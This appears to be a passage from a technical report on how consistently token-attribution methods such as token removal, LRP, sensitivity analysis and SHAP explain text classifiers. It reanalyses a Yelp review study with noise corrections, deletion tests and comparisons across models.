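For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a simpler model, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features such as the proportion of adjectives. Training always reached the same solution, so the explanations were identical each time, but the model's accuracy was only 88.9%.

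These correlations are much lower than the Yelp study's repeatability, but they are for local scores in two short texts, with a new model each time. Averaging over thousands of texts could cancel some of the differences between models and make global scores more stable, but it would not remove consistent differences, such as one model relying on punctuation in every article while another relies on nouns.

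### Correlated features

Retraining is most likely to change the ranking when two features carry nearly the same information. If "rude" and "unfriendly" always appeared together in a data set, a model could rely on either word and predict equally well, so the random seed might determine which one it used.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if equally good models rank two features in opposite orders, no method can produce a ranking that matches every model, stays the same after retraining, and places one feature above the other. A method has to give up one of these properties, for example by reporting the two features as tied to keep the ranking stable.

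Caraker and colleagues measured the effect on medical data with 30 features of breast tumours, which form 435 pairs. They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees in sequence, and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of cases. They found 102 unstable pairs when all models had the same training and test data, and 162 when each model had its own random split. They attribute the difference to the changing test sets, but the training data also changed, which may explain part of it. The most extreme example was a tumour's largest perimeter and largest area, which have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

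High correlation alone does not cause flips. Two other tumour features had a correlation of 0.82 but flipped only 2% of the time, because one was clearly more important than the other.

The effect was smaller for individual words. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on the 20 Newsgroups posts, using weighted counts of 1,000 words as features. The average Spearman correlation between the models' word rankings was 0.905. The least stable pair was "eternal" and "hell", which swapped order 19% of the time. The researchers attribute this stability to most words in such data being only weakly correlated. Explanations of single posts were much less stable, and the top word was unstable in 60% of posts.

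The Yelp SVM should be less prone to such swaps than a model based on word counts, which can give "crappy" a large weight and "shitty" a small one. The SVM receives only averaged word vectors, so words with similar vectors must affect it in similar ways.

### Separating the data from the training run

A second paper from the same group, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), measured how much of the variation comes from the data and how much from the model. The researchers generated seven artificial data sets and trained models with seven seeds on each, for 49 combinations. The data had 50 features in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. For each combination, they chose the best of 30 models with different settings and calculated its global SHAP scores on held-out data.

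Differences between data sets accounted for 37.6% of the variance in the scores, and differences between seeds for 40.6%. The remaining 21.8% came from interactions and noise. An analyst who changed only the data in this experiment would have missed about as much variation as they found. Balfaqih and Arief's freight study changed the data split in every run, so its repeatability figures are harder to separate into these sources.

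Caraker and colleagues trace part of the variation to XGBoost's sequential training, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to use one feature from a correlated group, it removes much of the group's shared signal but leaves that feature with a slight advantage in later trees. Over many trees, importance becomes concentrated on that feature, even though its initial selection was almost arbitrary. In their experiments, a single model with about 15,000 trees gave less repeatable rankings than averages over separately trained smaller models.

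Averaging scores over $K$ separately trained models reduces the run-specific part of the variance from $m^2$ to $m^2/K$. On the breast cancer data, with the data split fixed, rankings from the best single model had an average Spearman coefficient of 0.376 across 50 runs. Averaging SHAP scores over a varied selection of up to 30 models raised it to 0.925.

Features that are almost equally important may need averages over more models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the order of the perimeter and area features still flipped 30% of the time with averages over 25 models. It never flipped with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so every average of that size would have been the same.

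An average over several models describes what they have in common, but a bank that uses one classifier needs to know which words affect that classifier. The validator should therefore explain the model in use, and use retraining to check whether its top words are likely to stay the same after the next update.

### A constant error also repeats

Repeatability cannot reveal an error that a method makes every time. Suppose each word's true mean is the sum of its real importance to the model, with a spread of 0.03, and an unrelated fixed error, with a spread of 0.04. The true means then have a spread of 0.05, because $0.03^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.05^2$. With 100 occurrences of each word, the training and evaluation lists still have an expected correlation of 0.96, but each list's correlation with real importance is only 0.59.

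A method that scored each word by its number of letters would give each word the same score in any two samples, even after the model was retrained, but would explain nothing about the model. High repeatability is therefore evidence of low sampling noise, but not of faithfulness. Low repeatability is more conclusive, because a list that changes a great deal from sample to sample is too noisy to use if the model and the source of the texts have stayed the same.

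## Reading the correlation table of the Yelp study

Two noisy lists of scores will have a low correlation even if the methods behind them measure the same thing. An analyst should therefore check how much noise could have lowered the correlation before attributing low agreement to a real difference between methods. Gholizadeh and Zhou published enough numbers for this check, because they correlated all six of their lists with one another.

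### The six lists

| | Removal, training | Removal, evaluation | LRP, training | LRP, evaluation | Sensitivity, training | Sensitivity, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, training | 1.00 | **0.96** | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Removal, evaluation | **0.96** | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| LRP, training | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| LRP, evaluation | 0.66 | 0.67 | **0.90** | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
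| Sensitivity, training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1.00 | **0.95** |
| Sensitivity, evaluation | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.36 | **0.95** | 1.00 |

The bold numbers are the repeatabilities: 0.96 for token removal, 0.95 for sensitivity analysis and 0.90 for LRP. The other numbers are correlations between different methods, four for each pair because each method has two lists.

Token removal and LRP agree best, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.67. The correlations are between 0.47 and 0.49 for token removal and sensitivity analysis, and only between 0.31 and 0.36 for LRP and sensitivity analysis. Even the least repeatable method correlates with itself far more strongly than any two methods correlate with each other.

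LRP and sensitivity analysis agreed least, which is a little surprising because both explained the same CNN with the same software package, while token removal explained the SVM. Gholizadeh and Zhou remark that many of the methods in that package gave very similar results, but these two did not.

There is also weak evidence of noise in the lists. For every pair of methods, the correlation between the two evaluation lists is the highest of the four. The evaluation lists average over about twice as many bad reviews as the training lists, so they should contain less noise. But the four correlations for a pair never differ by more than 0.05.

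### How much of the gap is noise

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank coefficient, published a correction for noise. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two repeatabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{XX}\, r_{YY}}}$$

Here $r_{XX}$ and $r_{YY}$ are the repeatabilities of methods $X$ and $Y$. The formula follows from the model in the previous section, in which unrelated errors shrink the correlation by the factor in the denominator, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The corrected value estimates the correlation the two methods would have if we could score unlimited reviews.

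The denominator is also the highest correlation we can expect between the two lists. If token removal and LRP measured the same thing and differed only through noise, their lists would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.90} = 0.93$.

We should use the correlations between one method's training list and the other's evaluation list. When two methods score the same reviews, one odd review can distort both lists, and such shared errors would raise the correlation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) take the same precaution when they compare two scores of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn. They compute them from separate training runs.

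Each pair of methods has two such cross-split correlations. We can combine them with a geometric mean, as Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, do with all four correlations between two pairs of measurements. This has the advantage that the different noise levels of the training and evaluation lists cancel out. For token removal and LRP, the result is

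$$\frac{\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.64}}{\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.90}} = \frac{0.65}{0.93} = 0.70$$

| Methods | Observed across splits | Ceiling set by noise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and LRP | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Removal and sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| LRP and sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.35 |

The correction raises the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.05. Most of the disagreement is therefore systematic, and scoring more reviews would not remove it. Noise could explain the whole gap between token removal and LRP only if LRP's repeatability were about 0.44 instead of 0.90.

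Noise can matter much more than this. The two difficulty scores that Li and Ni compared had an observed correlation of 0.64, almost the same as that between token removal and LRP, but correcting for noise raised it to 0.88. The scores varied a lot between training runs, with estimated repeatabilities of 0.58 and 0.84 over eight runs.

### What the correction assumes

Spearman's formula assumes that each word's errors average out to zero, and that one method's errors are unrelated to the other's. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as lower it, and that the formula is correct only when the errors are uncorrelated and add to the true values.

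We can partly check for shared errors in the Yelp lists. If methods shared errors when they scored the same reviews, lists from the same split would correlate better than lists from different splits. For token removal and LRP, the average correlation is 0.65 in both cases. For the other two pairs, the same-split average is higher by 0.01 at most. Shared errors were a bigger problem for Li and Ni, whose two scores had errors that correlated at 0.28 when the scores came from the same training run. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised their estimate by 0.15.

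The formula also works with variances and covariances, so it suits Pearson's coefficient, which Gholizadeh and Zhou probably used. If they used Spearman's rank coefficient, the corrected values are only approximate.

The formula is also unreliable when repeatability is low, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* describes a simulation of psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, in which the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. With only two training runs, Li and Ni got impossible values, above 1 in absolute value, for 70 of 100 image classes. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, cites a study of schoolchildren in which two self-image questionnaires had a correlation of 0.57 and reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The formula gives 1.03, while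 Moss's method, which allows for uncertainty in all three numbers, gives a 95% range of 0.84 to 1.

The Yelp repeatabilities are high enough to avoid this. Dividing by 0.92 raises a correlation by less than a tenth, and a small error in the repeatabilities would hardly change the result. But we can't compute a proper interval because Gholizadeh and Zhou do not report how many words passed their threshold or how the correlations vary when the reviews are resampled.

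The hardest question is what to count as noise. Csárdi and colleagues compared the amount of each yeast gene's messenger RNA (the working copy of its instructions) with the amount of protein made from it. Repeated measurements within one study had median correlations of 0.97 for RNA and 0.93 for protein, but measurements from different studies had medians of only 0.62 and 0.57. They conclude that much of the agreement within a study probably comes from biases that a single technique reproduces every time.

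The median correlation between RNA and protein levels was 0.54. Correcting it with repeatabilities from within studies gives 0.57, which would imply that RNA levels explain about a third of the variation in protein levels. Correcting it with repeatabilities from different studies gives 0.91, which would imply that they explain more than four fifths.

The Yelp repeatabilities are like those from within a single yeast study, because Gholizadeh and Zhou trained one SVM and one CNN and changed only the reviews. Retraining the CNN would probably change the LRP scores more than switching reviews did. If LRP's repeatability fell to 0.71, the value in the invented retraining example, the corrected correlation with token removal would rise from 0.70 to 0.79. Some of the systematic disagreement may therefore come from this particular CNN rather than from LRP itself, though 0.79 is still well below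 1.

### Deleting the top words

Gholizadeh and Zhou also ran a deletion test, because a correlation cannot show which of two lists is better. For each list, they removed the top-scored words from the bad reviews in the evaluation set, had the SVM classify those reviews again, and recorded how far its recall fell. If a list contains the words the SVM relies on, deleting them should make the SVM miss many bad reviews.

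| Words deleted | Removal, training | Removal, evaluation | LRP, training | LRP, evaluation | Sensitivity, training | Sensitivity, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.211 | 0.212 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.353 | 0.330 | 0.209 | 0.215 |
| 150 | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.485 | 0.472 | 0.273 | 0.269 |
| 200 | 0.462 | 0.456 | 0.583 | 0.574 | 0.277 | 0.269 |
| 250 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.291 |
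| 300 | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.711 | 0.700 | 0.381 | 0.390 |

The SVM originally caught 85% of the bad reviews. With 300 words from the evaluation lists, this recall fell by 70 percentage points for LRP, 63 for token removal and 39 for sensitivity analysis, to about 15%, 22% and 46%.

LRP's lead over token removal varies a lot. On the evaluation lists, it is 0.118 with 200 words but only 0.005 with 100. The larger gaps are too big to be explained by the choice of test reviews, since a recall measured on 10,058 reviews has a sampling error of about half a percentage point. Sensitivity analysis matches token removal at 50 words but does much worse with longer lists.

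The training and evaluation lists of the same method have nearly the same effect, differing by at most 0.023, which fits their high repeatability. But LRP, the least repeatable method, did best, and sensitivity analysis did worst despite a repeatability of 0.95. Three methods are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the most repeatable list is not always the most useful.

### Did LRP outperform the other methods?

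Deleting the tokens on Gholizadeh and Zhou's LRP list damaged the classifier more than deleting those on the other lists. They conclude from this test that LRP explains the classifier better than token removal or sensitivity analysis, but the lists differed in more than the method, so it is less clear that LRP itself made the difference.

Token removal was applied to a different model from the other two methods, and two models can give similar answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, measuring agreement with $r^2$, the square of Pearson's coefficient. The median $r^2$ across pairs of models was 0.72 for their predictions but only 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words, even though the explanation method was the same for every model. These values correspond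 to correlations of about 0.85 and 0.41. The median $r^2$ was 0.45 for the effects of deleting whole sentences.

The effect is probably smaller in the Yelp study. The CNN learned from the SVM's predictions and started from the same word vectors, and averaging over many reviews may cancel some of the differences. But although the two models gave the same label to 93% of the training reviews, their explanations may still differ. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any two-class model, one can construct another that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The CNN's input was also limited to 100 words per review, whereas the SVM averaged all the words, so some words in long reviews affected the SVM without receiving an LRP score.

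The use of two different models could explain part of token removal's disagreement with LRP and with sensitivity analysis, but not the corrected correlation of 0.35 between LRP and sensitivity analysis, since both methods were used to explain the CNN.

The deletion test should have put LRP at a disadvantage, because Gholizadeh and Zhou ran it on the SVM, which token removal had explained directly, whereas LRP had explained the CNN. LRP's list still did better, which makes the result more interesting, but the CNN may be part of the reason.

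Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared all three kinds of score on one model, a recurrent network that classifies sentences from film reviews. They deleted up to three words from each sentence. In one test they deleted the highest-scored words from correctly classified sentences, and in the other they deleted the lowest-scored words from misclassified sentences. The results are on a scale where 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words chosen by removal scores based on probabilities.

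| Score | Highest-scored words deleted | Lowest-scored words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, change in probability | 100 | 100 |
| Removal, change in raw score | 96 | 50 |
| LRP | 97 | 49 |
| Input times slope | 66 | 31 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 35 | −18 |

Sensitivity analysis again did much worse than LRP, but LRP did not beat token removal. Arras and colleagues point out that the test favours removal scores because it repeats the operation that produced them. Token removal had much the same advantage in the Yelp study and still did worse than LRP. One difference is that the recurrent-network test chose the words separately for each sentence, while the Yelp test deleted one global list from every review. The LRP row shows only the best of four LRP rules. The other three scored between −3 and 15 in the first test, but the rules differ in how they treat multiplications inside a recurrent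 network, and the Yelp CNN has no such multiplications.

Sensitivity analysis discards the signs that token removal and LRP keep, and this difference alone can reduce a correlation to zero. Suppose seven words have signed scores of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an unsigned method gives each word the square of its signed score. The two methods rank the words identically by magnitude, but their correlation is 0. Taking the absolute values of the signed scores first raises the correlation to 0.96.

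The lack of signs in the sensitivity analysis scores could therefore explain much of their low agreement with the other two methods. It does not affect the correlation between token removal and LRP, which both produce signed scores.

They could also explain much of the poor deletion result. A sensitivity list can include strong words of praise, and deleting "delicious" from a bad review makes the review look worse, so the SVM becomes more likely to catch it. The training list shows a hint of this. Deleting 100 words instead of 50 did not make the SVM miss more bad reviews, and the loss of recall fell slightly, from 0.211 to 0.209.

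A test on another CNN for Yelp reviews suggests that sensitivity analysis is not always so poor at finding relevant text. *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (2018) reports the CNN's accuracy after deleting the most relevant phrase features, the short word sequences picked out by its filters. After seven deletions, accuracy was 59.7% with LRP, 63% with sensitivity analysis and 99.3% with random choices, so LRP and sensitivity analysis differed by only about three points on the same model. The test differs from the Yelp study's in several ways, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap of 0.31 between the two methods' global lists to their local scores.

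The CNN was trained on both sets of evaluation reviews, so the repeatabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 may be higher than they would be on new reviews. If so, noise explains somewhat more of the disagreement than the correction accounts for. Token removal's 0.96 doesn't have this problem, because the SVM wasn't trained on the evaluation reviews.

This could also have given LRP an advantage in the deletion test, because the CNN had been given the SVM's classifications of the test reviews. The advantage was probably small. Token removal's evaluation list also drew on those reviews, but with 300 words it did only 0.01 better than its training list. Sensitivity analysis had the same possible advantage as LRP and came last.

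Gholizadeh and Zhou did not report the effect of deleting random words, so it is hard to tell how good a fall of 0.39 is. Zafar and colleagues show why this comparison matters. They measured the percentage of tokens they had to drop, starting with the highest-scored, before the model changed its label. For BERT on financial headlines, it was 68% with gradient size and 72% with random scores, so gradient size was barely better than chance. On short biographies, the figures were 28% and 51%, a much clearer difference.

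A random baseline would show whether the sensitivity list contains useful information about the SVM, and how much of the fall for the other lists comes simply from deleting a lot of text. It would not change the order of the three Yelp methods.

**Word frequency.** Deleting a word changes only the reviews that contain it, so deleting two different lists of 300 words can remove very different amounts of text. Suppose each word on the first list appears in 30 of the 10,058 bad reviews and each word on the second appears in 100. Deleting the first list then removes an average of 0.9 words per review, and deleting the second removes three. If the words were scattered at random, the first deletion would change about 59% of the reviews and the second about 95%, even if every word on both lists mattered equally to the SVM.

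The published results put a lower limit on how common the words were. Deleting the top 50 words on LRP's evaluation list made the SVM miss about 2,770 more bad reviews, so those words must appear in at least 55 bad reviews each on average. The minimum for token removal's list is 42. Both real counts could be much higher, but Gholizadeh and Zhou do not report them.

Word frequency can't explain the low correlations, because each word counts once however often it appears, and the correction already accounts for the extra noise in rarer words' scores. But frequency could explain all of LRP's lead over token removal in the deletion test. To rule this out, an analyst could delete the same number of word occurrences for each list, instead of the same number of listed words, and compare each result with that of deleting random words of similar frequency.

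## Why different methods give different scores

Correcting for sampling noise hardly raised the Yelp correlations, so most of the disagreement between token removal, LRP and sensitivity analysis must have other causes. The methods measure different quantities, and words in a text can overlap or interact. The methods may also have been applied to different models, and deleting words produces texts unlike the model's training data. The rules for combining local scores into global ones can lower the correlation further. An analyst can test for each of these causes.

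### Methods that measure different quantities

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements to five choices. Most methods involve only some of them, and papers often leave them unstated.

| Choice | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a word to be absent? | Fill the gap with any word, or only with words that fit the rest |
| Reference | What do we compare the text with? | An empty text, or a typical one |
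| Path | How do we get from the reference to the text? | Raise all inputs together, or one after another |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts do we try? | Texts missing one word, or texts missing half their words |
| Conservation rule | What total do we divide among the words, and how? | LRP's proportional rule |

The value function matters most for words that occur together. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "Hong" and "Kong" and the other half contain neither. A classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "Hong" and 0 otherwise, so it ignores "Kong". Its average output is 0.5.

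To compute Shapley values for a review with both words, we need the model's expected output when only one of them is known. One option is to fill in the missing word at random, ignoring the known word. "Hong" then scores 0.5 and "Kong" scores 0. The other option is to fill it in consistently with the known word. "Kong" then implies "Hong", so either word alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second word adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders in which the words can be added, each scores 0.25.

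Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about this. Janzing and colleagues recommend the first option for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues object that it runs the model on combinations that never occur in real data. A model validator who wants to know which words the classifier uses should prefer the first option, because it gives "Kong" a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a reference input to the real one, so its scores depend on both the reference and the path. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. If we start from (0, 0) and raise both inputs together, each scores 1/2. If we start from (1, 0), only the second input changes, so the scores are 0 and 1. We also get 0 and 1 from (0, 0) if we raise the first input to 1 before raising the second, because the output stays at zero until the second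 input starts to rise.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in a 2022 paper, which Sarpong and Commey cite, that eight common explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, deletion and several gradient methods, all approximate the model with a linear function near the input. The methods differ in which neighbouring inputs they use and how they measure the approximation's error.

If the model is curved, the choice of neighbours can change the answer completely. Take another of Sarpong and Commey's examples, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the curve has almost levelled off:

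| Where we measure the slope | Slope |
|---|---|
| At $x = 1$ exactly | 0.034 |
| From $x = 0.5$ to $x = 1$ | 0.15 |
| From $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ | 0.99 |

A gradient method uses the first slope, so the input looks almost irrelevant. Setting the input to zero uses the last slope and shows that the whole output depends on it.

### When two methods give the same scores

Some methods that look different give identical scores under certain conditions. Sarpong and Commey list several such results:

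| Methods | Conditions |
|---|---|
| LRP with the $\varepsilon$ rule, and gradient times input | A network of ReLU units without biases, with the same rule in every layer |
| KernelSHAP and exact Shapley values | KernelSHAP uses every combination of words instead of a sample, and both methods fill in absent words without regard to the others |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) and Integrated Gradients | Only linear layers and functions that never change direction, the same reference, and small changes in the input |

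DeepLIFT resembles LRP, but it divides the difference between the model's output and its output for a reference input among the input tokens. DeepLIFT's scores match those of Integrated Gradients only under conditions that attention layers break, so the two methods' scores can differ on transformers.

The first result is the most useful one for the Yelp study. We can check it on a tiny network with two inputs, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$:

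$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a - b) = 1, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a + b) = 3, \qquad f = 3h_1 + h_2 = 6$$

LRP gives each hidden unit a relevance of 3. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to $h_1$, a total of 1, so they receive 6 and −3 from it. They contributed 2 and 1 to $h_2$, so they receive 2 and 1 from it. Adding these gives final scores of 8 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. The slopes of $f$ are 4 and −2, and multiplying them by the inputs also gives 8 and −2.

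| Method | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 8 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −2 |
| Removal, setting the input to zero | 5 | −2 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 16 | 4 |

Removal gives $a$ a lower score because $h_1$ cannot fall below zero. The slope at the current input does not reflect this limit.

Max-pooling does not break the match between LRP and gradient times input, because slopes, like relevance, pass only through the winning phrase. If the Yelp CNN had no biases, LRP and sensitivity analysis would therefore start from the same 300 slopes for each word:

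$$\text{LRP} = \sum_{d=1}^{300} x_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \sum_{d=1}^{300} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right)^2$$

These sums can rank words in opposite orders. For example, if word vectors had two numbers, a word with the vector (1, −1) and slopes of 3 and 3 would get an LRP score of 0 and a sensitivity score of 18. A word with the vector (2, 2) and slopes of 1 and 1 would get an LRP score of 4 and a sensitivity score of 2. This may explain why LRP and sensitivity analysis had the lowest correlation in the Yelp study.

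An analyst could test whether the biases matter by also computing gradient times input on the CNN. If those scores correlate closely with LRP's, the biases matter little, and the disagreement with sensitivity analysis would come from how each method combines the slopes.

How much two methods disagree also depends on the model. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) applied five methods to 20 neural networks that sort news articles by topic. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of methods by how much their top 11 words differed, then compared these rankings between networks. Kendall's coefficient averaged 0.67, so the order was similar but far from fixed. This average is somewhat too high because it excludes coefficients that were not statistically significant. No pair of methods consistently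 disagreed most across the study's four data sets, so a low correlation on one classifier only weakly predicts how much the same two methods will agree on another.

### Words that overlap or interact

Suppose a classifier treats a review as bad if it contains "mouldy" or "cockroach", and finding both adds nothing. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the words are present and 0 otherwise, the output is

$$f = \min(1,\, a + b)$$

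In a review with both words, the output is 1. Removing either word alone leaves it at 1, so both removal scores are zero, even though removing both words lowers the output by 1. The gradient is also zero, because $a + b$ is already 2 and a small change in either input doesn't affect the output.

To compute Shapley values, we start with neither word and add them one at a time. The first word raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each scores 1/2.

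For a classifier that reacts only when both words are present, $f = ab$, the removal scores add up to more than the output. Removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word scores 1 and the total is 2.

| | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change when we remove one word | 0 | 1 |
| Change when we remove both | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

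Sarpong and Commey describe deletion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single case, in which all the other words are present. That case is enough if the words' effects add up. Otherwise, deletion understates the importance of redundant words and overstates the importance of words that rely on each other for their effect.

LRP's scores for the redundant words depend on how it treats the bias. One way to build the function from ReLU units is

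$$\min(1,\, a+b) = \max(0,\, a+b) - \max(0,\, a+b-1)$$

When both words are present, the first unit has a relevance of 2 and the second a relevance of −1. Each word receives 1 from the first unit. The second unit has a bias of −1. If we spread that bias evenly over the two inputs, as Arras and colleagues do, each word receives −1/2 from the second unit, for a total of 1/2, which equals its Shapley value. If we leave the bias out of the inputs' contributions, as AttnLRP does, each word receives −1 from the second unit, for a total of zero, which equals gradient times input.

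Converting a raw score into a probability can also make words look redundant, because a probability close to 1 changes little when the raw score drops. If two words each contribute 3 to a raw score of 6, removing one lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. This may explain part of the gap between token removal and LRP in the Yelp study, since token removal used probabilities and LRP probably did not. Repeating token removal with the SVM's raw score would show how much of the gap the conversion explains.

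Averaging over many reviews does not solve the problem if a word usually appears alongside similar complaints.

A direct test is to delete words in pairs. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in output when we delete word $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the fall when we delete both words, then

$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j$$

is zero when the effects add up. It is 1 for the redundant pair above and −1 for the pair that must occur together. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs, but an analyst can limit the test to the words that the two methods score most differently. With ten such words, there are only 45 pairs.

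### Models that differ

The Yelp study applied token removal to the SVM and the other two methods to a CNN trained to imitate it. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) measured how much the choice of model can matter. They trained several classifiers on each of three tasks, one of which was separating good from bad Yelp reviews. The classifiers included an SVM, XGBoost, BERT and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text in order. For each text, they compared the models' most important words, using LIME, SHAP and a built-in score for each type of model.

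They print the top ten words for one review, which praises a burrito restaurant. Counting the words that each model's list shares with the SVM's list gives:

| Compared with the SVM | Built-in scores | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| LSTM | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| BERT | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The LIME column shows the effect of the model more clearly because it uses the same method for both models. The built-in scores are coefficients for the SVM and attention weights for BERT, so differences in that column reflect both the model and the method.

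The averages over all texts follow the same pattern. With every method, the SVM and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks. LIME usually made the models look more alike than their built-in scores did. Lai and colleagues think this is because LIME depends only on what a model predicts, not on how it works.

For film-review sentences, two models generally shared more top words when they agreed on the label than when they disagreed, as the researchers expected. This was not the case for fake hotel reviews with any of the three methods, or for Yelp reviews with LIME. Two models can therefore give a review the same label because of different words.

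Longer texts usually had less overlap too. Redundancy could be one reason, since a long review can make the same complaint in several ways. But a long text also has more words to choose from, so the overlap would fall even if both lists were random.

### Models with the same predictions

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five models on each of 24 data sets, from medical records to spam, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Four of the models were based on decision trees and the fifth was a logistic regression. All five gave the same label to about 68% of the test cases. For those cases only, Thackshanaramana computed each model's SHAP values and correlated the feature rankings of every pair of models.

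Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a Spearman coefficient below 0.5, and 18.0% had one below 0.3. The average coefficient was 0.68 between two tree-based models but 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

The differences often affected the highest-ranked features. On an income data set, Thackshanaramana compared XGBoost with logistic regression for 200 people who got the same label from both. The top three features differed in at least one place for 99.5% of these people. XGBoost's top three were usually marital status, relationship and occupation. Logistic regression's were usually education, sex and age, so an auditor looking for an effect of sex would usually find sex in only that model's top three.

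Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model is the main cause. A linear model's SHAP value for a feature depends only on that feature's own value and weight:

$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

A tree can learn that education matters more for people with long work experience, so its score for education can also depend on experience. According to the paper's theorem, if the true relationship contains at least one such interaction, two tree-based models will agree more with each other than with a linear model, however much data there is.

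In the theorem and the experiments, "identical predictions" means the same label, even if one model gives that label a probability of 0.55 and another 0.99. SHAP also runs the models on altered inputs, where they may disagree. If two models computed the same function everywhere, their exact SHAP values would be the same. The theorem is therefore about models that compute different functions but assign the same labels to the cases compared.

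**The explanation software also differed.** Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. The two programs can treat absent features differently, which may account for part of the 0.26 gap between the averages. When the study used LIME for all models on five data sets, the gap was only 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different types of model look more alike. Both explanations are plausible, and the study does not distinguish between them.

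A further experiment tested whether randomness in training could explain the differences in scores. With the same training and test data, the scores from two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.37 for XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, which the study used in its main experiment, so the two XGBoost models were probably identical. If so, the experiment shows little about how much retraining would change the scores.

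Neural networks do not fit the account well. In another comparison, the coefficient was below 0.5 for 34.4% of pairs of neural networks, 10.0% of pairs of tree-based models, and 40.1% of pairs that combined a linear model with a tree-based one. Thackshanaramana suspects that the networks' random starting weights are the cause and acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this.

Müller and colleagues provide better evidence on that point, because their 20 news classifiers differed only in their starting weights. The networks gave the same labels and almost the same probabilities, with an average distance of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the top-scored words often differed greatly between two networks with each of the five explanation methods.

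Most of Thackshanaramana's data sets are tables of measurements, so the 35.4% figure may not apply to text classifiers. One exception has 856 text features, and 61.4% of its comparisons were below 0.5, the highest rate the paper reports for any data set. Most of those features probably have almost no effect on any one prediction, so noise in their ranking could lower the coefficient even if the models relied on the same few words.

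The Yelp CNN learned to imitate the SVM, so it should resemble the SVM more closely than most of these models resemble each other. An analyst could measure how much the two differ by running token removal on both and correlating their token-importance scores. A correlation near 1 would mean that the change of model explains little of the disagreement between token removal and LRP.

The same test works for a single word. "Outrageous" scored much higher with LRP on the CNN than with token removal on the SVM. If token removal on the CNN also gave it a high score, the difference would probably come from the change of model. If the score stayed low, the difference would more likely come from the method.

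### Texts unlike the training data

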